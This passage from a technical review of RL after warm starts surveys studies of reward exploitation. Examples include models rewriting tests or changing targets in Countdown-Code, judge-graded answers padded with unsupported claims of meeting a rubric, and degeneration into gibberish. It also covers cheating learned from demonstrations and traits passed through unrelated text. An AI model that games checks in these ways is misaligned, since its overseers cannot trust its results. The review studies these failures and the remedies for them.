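| Direct RL, planning first | 1221 | 8.12 |
| More pretraining, then RL with planning | 1447 | 8.69 |

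Direct RL worked with both prompts. The model that wrote without planning started at a rating of about 200. The model that planned first scored near zero on writing in the early steps, while it was learning to separate its plan from the text, but it later overtook the other.

Wu and colleagues conclude that RL consistently beats SFT, but in their results this held only for the models that planned first. Without planning, direct RL finished almost 300 points below SFT on Arena-Write. On WritingBench, SFT and the two direct RL runs were nearly level. The Arena-Write judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the starting point for the writing reward model, so the RL models may have learned to produce writing that this judge in particular scores highly.

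The best model had also seen something close to demonstrations. Its extra pretraining covered 30 billion tokens, mostly books, but 1% of them, or about 300 million, were reasoning and answers from the earlier planning model. Wu and colleagues say this text helped the model learn the format early, and the model's rating was already above 1,000 when RL began. They did not report a run with ordinary SFT followed by RL, so the experiment does not show whether a conventional warm start would have helped or harmed.

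Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to that test in *Writing-Zero*. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base on mostly Chinese writing tasks with a judge that compares two responses at a time. For each prompt, the method picks a random response from the group as the reference. Responses the judge prefers to the reference get an advantage of 1, and the others get −1. The method drops groups whose results are too one-sided, with an average above 0.6 or below −0.6.

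This reward does not require the model to be good at the start. If the judge ranked 16 responses consistently, nine of the 16 possible references (56%) would produce a usable group, whether the responses were excellent or terrible. With a strict check and a 1% success rate, only 15% of groups would be usable.

Jia and colleagues also trained with an ordinary reward model that scores one response at a time, and they repeated both kinds of training starting from an SFT model. The first results column covers responses to 211 user requests, rated by a separate reward model whose scores agreed well with human judgements.

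| Start | Reward in RL | User requests | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No RL | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model | Single scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model | Comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| SFT model | No RL | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| SFT model | Single scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| SFT model | Comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The benefit of demonstrations depended heavily on the reward. The warm start added only 0.09 points on the user requests when the reward came from comparisons, but 0.86 when it came from single scores. Direct RL with single scores was the worst run. The model failed by exploiting its reward rather than by stalling, and it degenerated into gibberish while getting the highest WritingBench score of all.

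This happened with the single-score model even though it was the more accurate judge. On a test of creative writing, it agreed with people's preferences 64.7% of the time, while the comparison judge, which was the safer reward, agreed 57.5% of the time.

The table is limited as an ablation because the training algorithm changed along with the reward, and the SFT model, an in-house system that had already learned to reason and follow instructions, may have differed from the base model in other ways. Demonstrations also entered the direct run through the judge. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 1,000 example critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its own RL, to avoid instability early in that training.

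### Image models that reason before they draw

For image generation, *ReasonGen-R1* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reports one of the few ablations of a warm start with full figures. They wanted Janus-Pro-7B, a model that produces both text and images as sequences of tokens, to write a description of the scene and then draw it. The warm start used 200,000 images with descriptions written by versions of GPT-4.1. In the RL stage, another model, Qwen-2.5-VL 7B, classified each image as matching the prompt or not.

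GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Training of Janus-Pro-7B | GenEval overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, drawing immediately | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| SFT alone | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Direct RL | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The warm start was worth 0.18 in the final score, even though, as in *ASTER*, SFT alone left the model much worse than before.

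The untrained model already drew most GenEval prompts correctly, so scarce reward does not obviously explain the poor direct run. The problem was closer to a missing format. Janus-Pro normally writes text and draws images in separate sequences, and it could not switch from one to the other by itself. In the direct run, Zhang and colleagues told it to write its reasoning and then replaced its end-of-text token with the token that starts an image. The model may have drawn badly because it had never learned to use a long description in this way. Zhang and colleagues did not report direct RL without the written reasoning, so the result does not show that image models in general need a warm start.

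The warm start did not make RL stable by itself. Without a term to control it, entropy exploded after about 100 steps. With a fixed penalty, entropy fell until, at around step 80, the images became nearly uniform and the reward dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues needed a penalty that adjusted itself in both directions. The judge mattered even more. When they replaced it with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version, the warm-started model finished at 0.45, below the score for SFT alone.

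Two other projects favour a warm start but provide less evidence. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) reports significantly better results when SFT first teaches a model to reason about a prompt and rewrite it for the image generator. *GenAgent* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to call an image generator as a tool and improve on the result. SFT cut failed calls from 13.36% to 0.35% and raised the gain from a second attempt from 0.36 to 6.07 points. *GenAgent* argues that direct RL would be inefficient because of the model's weaknesses before SFT. The small gain from a second attempt supports this better than the failed calls do, since about 87% of calls already worked before SFT.

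### A video model that solved no mazes

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of direct RL in generation. They trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a 5-billion-parameter video model, to show a ball moving through a maze from start to goal. A tracking program extracted the ball's path from each video and compared it with the shortest route. The figures below are for regular grid mazes. The last column is the share of the route the ball followed before its first mistake.

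| Training of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | Exact route | Reached the goal | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct RL | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| SFT alone | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| SFT, then RL | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse reward. Under a strict check, a single wrong step means no reward, as in a long series of tool calls. A model that gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time gets all ten right only 2.8% of the time. With a visual quality score, every video gets some reward, and a slightly smoother one gets slightly more, whether or not the ball moves the right way.

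However, the reward in their main experiment gave partial credit. The exact route counted for 30%, correct steps for 50%, and keeping the maze's walls unchanged for 20%. In the ten-step example, the credit for correct steps would average 23%, so a model could improve well before it solved a whole maze.

If the direct run used this reward, zero reward cannot be the full explanation. The untrained model kept 85.5% of the maze unchanged, so its average reward would have been about 0.20, of which 0.17 came from the walls. Rewards may have varied enough between videos for RL to learn from, but mostly because of how well each video preserved the maze rather than where the ball went. Liu and colleagues do not report the direct run's wall score, which would help test this.

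After the warm start, even RL that rewarded only exact routes raised the exact-match rate from 33.3% to 58.3%, close to the 61.1% from the combined reward. The useful-group formula predicts this, since about 96% of groups of eight are useful at a success rate of one in three. RL also helped from a much lower start on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. But on mazes with curved paths, the exact-match rate fell from 56.9% to 47.9%.

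When a learned judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replaced the check, the warm-started model's exact-match rate fell from 33.3% to 11.1%. The judge gave high scores to videos in which the ball moved smoothly and purposefully along a wrong path, and full marks to one visibly glitchy video.

### Whether the medium or the reward makes the difference

Direct RL has worked on an image model, so the maze result may not apply to visual models in general. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied a version of the image model SD3.5-M trained with Flow-GRPO, the method that Liu and colleagues adapted for video. Like Wan, SD3.5-M is a flow model, which turns random noise into a picture or video in a series of steps. RL began from the released model with no added SFT stage, and its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

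The reward gave separate credit for the number of objects, their colours and their positions, but the credit for position was all-or-nothing. The model satisfied prompts about position in 16% of its images before RL and 94% afterwards. The original model had failed 31 of these prompts in all 32 attempts, and it still had no success on 11 of them after 128 attempts. The trained model succeeded on the 31 prompts 93% of the time.

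Zhang and Liu explain that the prompts share a weakness, which is that words such as "left of" had little effect on the original model's images. Learning to place a dog correctly therefore also helped the model place a cup. This transfer took time in their own smaller training runs. After 26,000 images, the model almost never solved the prompts it had always failed. After 78,000, it solved them 45% of the time if it had trained with both objects, but only 14% if it had trained with neither.

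Direct RL therefore worked in an image model despite a strict requirement because the model already succeeded on some prompts. The video model solved no mazes of any type before training, so it had no successes that could carry over to other mazes. Pretraining may explain much of that difference. Image models learn from captioned pictures, which are already much like demonstrations, whereas a video model has probably seen few correctly solved mazes.

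Strict checks can also cause collapse in text generation. *S-GRPO* (2026) covers image captioning, geometry and X-ray diagnosis, all with text output, and describes standard RL as collapsing under a strict pass-or-fail check when there is no warm start. It inserts correct answers during RL to prevent this, but a similar method did not prevent collapse in Hao and colleagues' tool-use experiments. Direct RL has succeeded for long-form writing, which is also text, so the reward and the starting success rate seem to matter more than the medium.

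There are too few published ablations to settle whether the need for a warm start depends on the type of reward. *Wan-R1* compares different rewards only after a warm start, *ReasonGen-R1* uses one type of reward throughout, and *Writing-Zero* compares two learned judges but doesn't test a strict reward. A direct test would train the same base model on the same generation task with a strict reward and a graded one, each with and without a warm start.

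Graded rewards also have drawbacks that the reward curve may not show. Wu and colleagues found that their writing model fell into stock openings such as "Early morning", added impressive words with little purpose, and repeated passages with small changes to reach the target length. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a measure that ignored synonyms to reward a model for naming the emotions in a video, and the model learned to list more and more words.

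In the image experiments, the KL penalty limited the damage. The model trained without it scored almost the same on GenEval, but it gave every picture the same pale background and drew nearly identical compositions for a given prompt. Ten of the 553 prompts became noticeably harder for that model, compared with one for the model trained with the penalty. Even with the penalty, variety among images for the same prompt fell by about a third.

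## Reward exploitation: whether demonstrations prevent it or teach it

In each case where a writing, image or video model exploited its judge, the reward had a flaw and some of the model's rollouts happened to benefit from it. A warm start doesn't fix the flaw, but it changes what the model produces when RL begins, so it could make early exploits either rarer or more common.

One claim is that demonstrations protect against reward exploitation, because a model that has already learned to do the task properly can get reward that way and will seldom find a shortcut. The opposite claim is that demonstrations can teach the exploit. If a few of them exploit the reward, the model learns to do the same occasionally, and RL strengthens the habit because it gets reward.

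The useful-group arithmetic applies to cheating as well as to honest success. If a model cheats in 0.01% of its rollouts, only about 0.08% of groups of eight contain a rollout that cheats. If it copies a teacher's 1.2% cheating rate, the share rises to about 9%. When the other seven rollouts fail, the one that cheats gets the same large advantage as a lone honest solution.

### A reward that rose while success stayed low

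There is little direct evidence that demonstrations prevent reward exploitation. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan et al., 2025) mainly studied whether RL can restore skills that a model loses during long SFT. The main task was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. The models were LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B, trained mostly with PPO.

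In an appendix, they report reward hacking when RL began with no SFT or from an early SFT checkpoint. Their evidence is one example run, in which the reward climbed while the success rate stayed low. They give no figures for this run, do not name its model or task, and do not describe how the model earned the extra reward.

That last omission matters because the result may have a harmless explanation. The checker for the card game distinguishes malformed answers, answers that use the wrong numbers, and well-formed answers that miss the target. If the reward penalised malformed answers most heavily, a model could raise its reward just by formatting its wrong answers better. Something similar happened in one of Bansal and colleagues' seeds, where the model got all its reward from the formatting bonus. Such a run counts as exploitation, but it is closer to a stall than to fooling the checker.

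The result also suggests that a brief warm start may not be enough. LLaMA had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, but RL restored lost skills only when it started from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model already solved roughly 40–80% of ordinary problems. Jin and colleagues think direct RL failed because the model followed the task poorly and so scored very low. If they are right, demonstrations help by making the model succeed often without exploiting the reward, and easier problems might protect it just as well.

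Jia and colleagues' writing experiments are better evidence that demonstrations prevent reward exploitation. With single scores as the reward, only the run that skipped demonstrations degenerated into gibberish. But their warm start came from a different in-house model, and in *Wan-R1* a video model exploited its learned judge despite a warm start.

### Demonstrations that passed the test by changing it

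*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports the opposite claim, using a task that measures the proxy reward and the true reward separately. The task uses Countdown, the arithmetic game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, but presents each problem as two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py` checks that the answer uses every number exactly once and reaches the target. The model returns both files and can change anything in either.

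The model is supposed to fill in the blank, but it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues trained on the proxy reward plus a basic formatting reward. They used the true reward only to measure exploitation, which they define as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0.

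OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 solutions for the warm start, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. The model had cheated in about 1.2% of those, or roughly 190. No one had asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

Developers commonly filter demonstrations this way, keeping only those that earn the reward. The filter cannot remove a successful cheat, and on hard problems it can make cheating a larger share of the data. Suppose a teacher solves 10% of problems honestly, cheats on 2% and fails the other 88%. Cheats make up 2% of its solutions but 17% of those left after the filter discards the failures. The effect was tiny for o4-mini because it passed nearly every test.

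Khalifa and colleagues ran GRPO on eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per problem. They describe the models as instruction-tuned, so "direct RL" here means RL without demonstrations of this task. Only two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the reward under direct RL. The other six got better at the game itself, even though cheating would have brought the same reward.

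Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had not learned to exploit the reward before, but after SFT on the o4-mini solutions, both began doing so within 100 steps of RL. In the final evaluation, both cheated on more than 96% of problems. Their true reward also fell, so they were cheating even on problems they could have solved.

The models hardly cheated when RL began, so a developer who tested them after SFT would probably have found nothing wrong. But the demonstrations had made cheating just common enough to occur during RL and be amplified.

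Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity, architecture and pretraining may all affect its susceptibility. The effect of size is hard to isolate because they updated all the weights of the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger ones.

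### How much cheating the data must contain

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had simply been trained on too few cheating examples. They built smaller sets of 2,000 demonstrations each, replacing honest solutions with cheating ones until 5%, 10% or 20% of the set was cheating, and kept the amount of training the same.

| Model | Exploitation with 5% cheating examples | With 10% or 20% |
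|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80%, but slower to rise | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |

More cheating in the data led to earlier exploitation in all three models and to a higher final rate of exploitation in the two Qwen models. The sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating examples is what matters, whereas earlier work on data poisoning found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size. Their experiment can't separate share from number, because in a set of 2,000 examples, raising the share from 5% to 10% also raises the number from 100 to 200.

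Comparing this test with the main experiment gives a little support to Khalifa and colleagues' conclusion. Llama-3.2-3B exploited the reward less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on only 100 among 2,000. Exploitation was more common when cheating examples made up a larger share of the data, even though there were fewer of them. The amount of SFT also differed, though, so a direct test would keep the number of cheating examples fixed and vary the number of honest ones.

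### Two ways of cheating

The demonstrations may also influence how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test after SFT and RL, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target instead of the test after direct RL. In one example, the smaller model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, so it set the target to 175.

Khalifa and colleagues infer that the demonstrations taught a particular method of cheating. That is plausible, since o4-mini's own cheats included rewriting the test. But the two models they compare differ in size, and only one had a warm start, so either factor could explain the difference. Training the same model with and without the warm start would show whether the demonstrations were responsible.

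The cheating also spread to other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the warm-started models on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, showing up to three tests for each task and hiding the rest. GPT-5 nano judged whether the models had cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after SFT and RL. The models wrote the expected answers into their code instead of rewriting the test, so they had learned something broader than a single trick. However, this comparison does not include models that had honest demonstrations before the same RL.

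### Cleaning the examples or changing the reward

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought exploitation below 20%, but their effects on honest performance were very different.

Two warnings not to alter the test each stopped the cheating quickly, but the stricter one drove the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting instead describes the loophole openly in the training prompt, so the model learns to cheat when told about it, and the developer removes that text after training. The model cheated almost every time during training and hardly ever once the text was removed, but its true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

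Reducing the reward for cheating worked better, and the true reward kept improving. The researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever the model cheated, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. GRPO's comparison within each group helps explain why. Suppose one rollout is honest, two cheat and one fails:

- With a penalty of 0.25, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. The mean is 0.625, so the update still encourages cheating.
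- With a penalty of 0.5, the cheating rollouts earn exactly the mean and get an advantage of zero.
- With a penalty of 0.75, they earn 0.25 against a mean of 0.375, so the update discourages cheating.

If a group contains only cheating and failed rollouts, cheating remains the better choice under all three penalties. Standard GRPO would cancel the penalty in that group because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A penalty therefore works best when the model can already solve many of the problems honestly, so a good warm start could also protect the model by making the penalty more effective.

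The best remedy was to remove the cheating demonstrations before SFT. After the same RL, exploitation stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version. Removing the demonstrations requires a reliable check of whether each solution works, but the developer has to run it only once. The penalty requires a way to detect cheating throughout RL. This is easy in Countdown-Code because every cheat changes part of a file that an honest model would leave alone, but other tasks may have no such simple sign.

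A developer can also check the RL tasks. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, inspected a public collection of about 15,000 tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. More than 60% had at least one problem, such as a weak checker or a description that did not match the test. After filtering the tasks and adding a penalty for repetitive behaviour, they got larger gains from RL with fewer than 30% of the tasks. They recommend SFT to teach weaker models the necessary skills they lack, rather than to make them honest, and think stronger models can start directly with RL.

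### Answers that claim to be good

A flawed reward is harder to check when it comes from a language model's judgement, which is one reason DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied answers to health and science questions graded with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. One criterion for a question about the pH of water, for instance, gives ten points for stating that pure water's pH changes with temperature. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the points awarded divided by the total positive points available.

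They compared SFT with on-policy distillation (OPD), another way of learning from a stronger model. In OPD the student writes the response. At each token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

OPD loss = sum over tokens of KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

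KL is the same measure of difference used in GRPO's KL penalty. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance and "therefore" 40%. SFT on a single answer pushes the student towards whichever word the teacher wrote, while OPD pushes it towards the 60/40 split. The student also gets guidance after its own mistakes, which may never occur in the teacher's answers. OPD therefore provides a warm start that uses a teacher but needs no finished demonstrations to copy.

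The students were instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. In both methods the teacher saw the rubric and the student did not. For the SFT answers, the researchers also told the teacher to maximise its score but not mention the rubric. They then ran RL from each warm start. At step 600, they searched the responses to a set of science questions for phrases that claimed correctness or compliance with the rubric. They had the same judge regrade the responses that contained such phrases and told it to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

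| Warm start before RL | Responses with such phrases | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| OPD | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model with the SFT warm start described its answer as complete and "at least 7000 words long" and got full marks, while the model with the OPD warm start wrote out real formulas and scored 0.648. Cheating also weakened the learning signal. In 41.2% of the SFT run's groups, all eight responses earned full marks, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from in those groups.

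The phrase search alone would be weak evidence, because an answer can contain self-praise and still be good. The large drop after regrading confirms that many of these answers lacked the required content. The regrading is less informative about OPD, because the researchers regraded only the 1.7% of responses that the search had found. The average could therefore hardly have fallen, and a different kind of cheating would have gone unnoticed.

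A second judge, GPT-4o mini, graded every response to a separate set of test questions, with similar instructions to ignore empty claims. On the science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.815 after SFT then RL and 0.829 after OPD then RL, a far smaller gap than the one in the table. The scores may come from different checkpoints, or the second judge may have missed some of the cheating. OPD followed by RL still scored highest in every comparison of this kind, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

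Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content, and that RL reinforced the claims because the judge accepted them. Another of their runs, in which they asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise its score, complicates this account. After SFT and RL, the student began writing instructions for an answer, such as "provide a quantitative example", instead of the answer itself. By step 896, a simple rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

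Exploitation therefore did not require telling the teacher to maximise its score. But the teacher still saw the rubric in this second run, so its answers may have followed the list of criteria too closely. SFT on answers from a teacher that had never seen the rubric, followed by the same RL and grading, would test this.

Choosing higher-scoring demonstrations also made little difference to the reward. For each of 4,500 health questions, Wang and colleagues generated eight teacher answers and trained models on the four that the judge scored highest, the four it scored lowest, or four chosen at random. After 300 steps of RL, the models trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers had similar average scores over three seeds. A developer who filters demonstrations this way must grade every one, but gains little if RL later trains the model to satisfy the same judge.

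### A careful procedure that reinforcement learning wore away

The effects of good demonstrations can also fade. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma-4B, an instruction-tuned medical model, on simulated decisions. In one task, the model must decide whether to renew a patient's medication. It can first ask about things like kidney function or side effects. The reward is the value of the final decision for that patient minus 0.03 for each question asked.

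The warm start used 800 simulated conversations that showed which questions to ask. Murphy and Saenz then ran ordinary GRPO and a version that gave extra training reward for informative questions. They evaluated every model with the original reward.

| Training | Average reward | High-risk patients | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
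| SFT, then GRPO with credit for informative questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

SFT made the model more careful and improved its decisions for high-risk patients. RL then raised the average reward but left those patients worse off than before any training. Only seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so a 0.163 drop in their reward lowered the overall average by 0.019, and gains on the other cases easily outweighed that loss.

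Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to asking fewer questions. That accounts for only about 0.045 of the 0.113 gain per case, so the model must also have made better final decisions for lower-risk patients. The result comes from one seed and only seven high-risk patients, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

This is exploitation only in a loose sense, because the model improved what the reward measured and did not fool the checker. But the average gave little weight to rare, dangerous cases. Extra credit for asking questions preserved the careful behaviour at an early checkpoint, but the advantage disappeared with more training.

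RL had a similar effect without a warm start. In a second task, diagnosing chest and abdominal pain, GRPO from the original model raised the average reward over three seeds but cut the number of questions it asked from 2.5 to 1.8. The average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though the test included only two such patients. The reward created the incentive to ask fewer questions, and the demonstrations in the first task did not remove it.

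Leaving examples out of the demonstrations caused a different problem. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the diagnostic training data, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RL would have had no instances of that choice to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model sometimes chose it. RL then improved the average result for high-risk patients, but the model followed a near-optimal procedure for them less often.

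### The examples or the warm start itself

*Countdown-Code* provides the clearest comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model did not learn to exploit the reward under direct RL, or after SFT on honest demonstrations. It exploited the reward 96% of the time when about one demonstration in 80 contained cheating. The last two cases both included SFT, so the content of the demonstrations made the difference.

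*OPD Before RL* does not isolate the content in the same way. Both of its main runs had a warm start and a teacher that saw the rubric, but they differed in who wrote the training text and in what the student had to match. The runs show that the method of learning from a teacher may affect exploitation. Wang and colleagues did not report the same search and regrading for direct RL, so it remains unclear whether skipping the warm start would have prevented exploitation. In the clinical study, the model learned the right behaviour from the demonstrations, and training on the reward then undid it.

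A comparison of finished models is even harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on the same tool-use tasks and found that R1-Zero exploited them substantially more often. The paper presents this as evidence about the effect of RL. But R1-Zero also lacked V3's demonstrations, so the result also fits the claim that demonstrations protect against exploitation. The comparison cannot show whether the difference came from the lack of demonstrations or the large amount of RL.

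*Countdown-Code* contains one hint that a warm start can protect a model even when some of the examples are bad. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct exploited the reward about 60% of the time after direct RL, but only about 19% of the time after SFT on data that was 95% honest. The first figure comes from a final evaluation and the second from a training curve, so they are not strictly comparable. Giving this model an entirely honest warm start, then the same RL and evaluation, would directly test whether good demonstrations can keep a model from an exploit it would otherwise find.

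## What a model keeps from its demonstrator and from its pretraining text

A model can learn to cheat from demonstrations and carry that habit into RL. It may also copy the demonstrator's tone, choice of language, way of checking work, or solutions to particular problems. SFT teaches all of these together because its loss counts every token in a demonstration, whether or not it helped solve the problem. RL affects each habit differently, depending on how it relates to reward.

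### How reward acts on an inherited habit

Suppose a warm-started model uses "I" in half of its rollouts, and four rollouts in a group of eight are correct. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If "I" appears in two correct rollouts and two wrong ones, their advantages add up to zero, so the update has no overall tendency to change how often the model uses it. If "I" appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, the advantages add up to 2, and the update tends to make "I" more likely even if the word didn't help the model get the answer right. Chance imbalances like this mostly cancel out over many groups, though they can still make a habit drift. RL keeps strengthening a habit that is consistently more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones.

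A harmful habit can survive reinforcement learning simply because it is too common. If 99.9% of rollouts share it, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a rollout without it, so GRPO rarely has an alternative to reward.

Bansal and colleagues' experiments on their own pretrained models fit this account. They trained the models on mathematics, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT lowered the average score by 4–8 points, while direct RL left it almost unchanged. The reward may not fully explain this difference, because SFT also tends to change a model's weights more than RL does.

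DeepSeek's edited demonstrations used "I", a style that RL had little reason to remove. After the first round of RL, DeepSeek used the model to write new demonstrations, and the mathematics example published in *DeepSeek-R1* begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the style persisted through thousands of rewards that did not depend on it.

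### Expert solutions that helped only on the training tasks

A warm start can also raise the reward during RL without improving performance on new tasks. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, found this when they trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's written policy. They ran 300 steps of GRPO with the same settings from three starting points:

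- **The original model.** Zeng and colleagues call it the base model, but it already solved 47.8% of the test tasks.
- **The model after SFT on expert solutions.** The expert was Gemma 4 31B, which solved 65.1% of the test tasks. SFT raised the smaller model to 53.3%.
- **The model after SFT on critiques of its own attempts.** This raised it to 60.3%.

The expert made the critiques by reviewing every step of the smaller model's attempts, with access to the reference actions and grading criteria. When a step was wrong, the training example kept the mistake in the conversation and added a message marking it as wrong. The model then learned to write the expert's explanation of the mistake, followed by a better action. It also trained on its own correct steps, at a tenth of the weight. It received no critiques at test time.

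During RL, the model that had learned from expert solutions earned more training reward than the original model, but its success rate on held-out tasks fell back to the level of direct RL. The model trained on critiques finished about five points above both and matched the direct run's best held-out result after only about 60 steps.

Zeng and colleagues hypothesise that the expert solutions taught patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplified. SFT and RL used the same tasks, so a copied pattern could earn reward when its task came up again, even if it was useless elsewhere. Reusing the tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because the critiques covered them too. But the critiques taught the model to recognise its own mistakes and gave it a seven-point head start.

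A direct test would run SFT on expert solutions to half of the tasks and RL on the other half. If the hypothesis is right, the higher training reward should disappear or carry over to held-out tasks. Researchers could also measure whether rollouts on the training tasks become more like the expert's solutions during RL. The original result also needs repeating, because Zeng and colleagues describe it as a case study of one model. If they validated the RL runs on the same 60 held-out tasks as their main experiments, five points is only about three tasks.

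A model can also learn only part of a procedure from imitation. On WebShop, a simulated online store, SFT on expert solutions cut Nemotron's success rate from 24.3% to 15.0%, although the expert succeeded 53.1% of the time. The model learned to search as the expert did but not to stop, so it kept looking for products until it ran out of turns. Zeng and colleagues did not run RL from this checkpoint. RL would have had a good chance of correcting the habit, since never buying earns no reward, and at a 15% success rate about 73% of groups of eight attempts would have mixed rewards. A shortcut that works on the training tasks is harder for RL to remove because it earns reward.

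### Traits carried by unrelated text

Filtering demonstrations removes only the habits a developer can see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

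Later work reproduced the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), GPT-4.1 initially named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time. After training on number lists from a copy that had been told to love owls, it did so 25% of the time. Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

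Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights away from that starting point. When the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, its weights tend to move in a similar direction, whatever the text is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the student learns a direction in its internal activations that reproduces the teacher's bias. In *Beyond Owls*, the skill did not transfer to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

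Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but it can happen when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* using Pythia, a family of small base models. The versions they used differed in their random starting weights or in the order of their pretraining text. They counted a run as transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

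| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and not when they updated the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the prompt. One student that had learned to favour wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt from training, but in 12.9% with an empty one.

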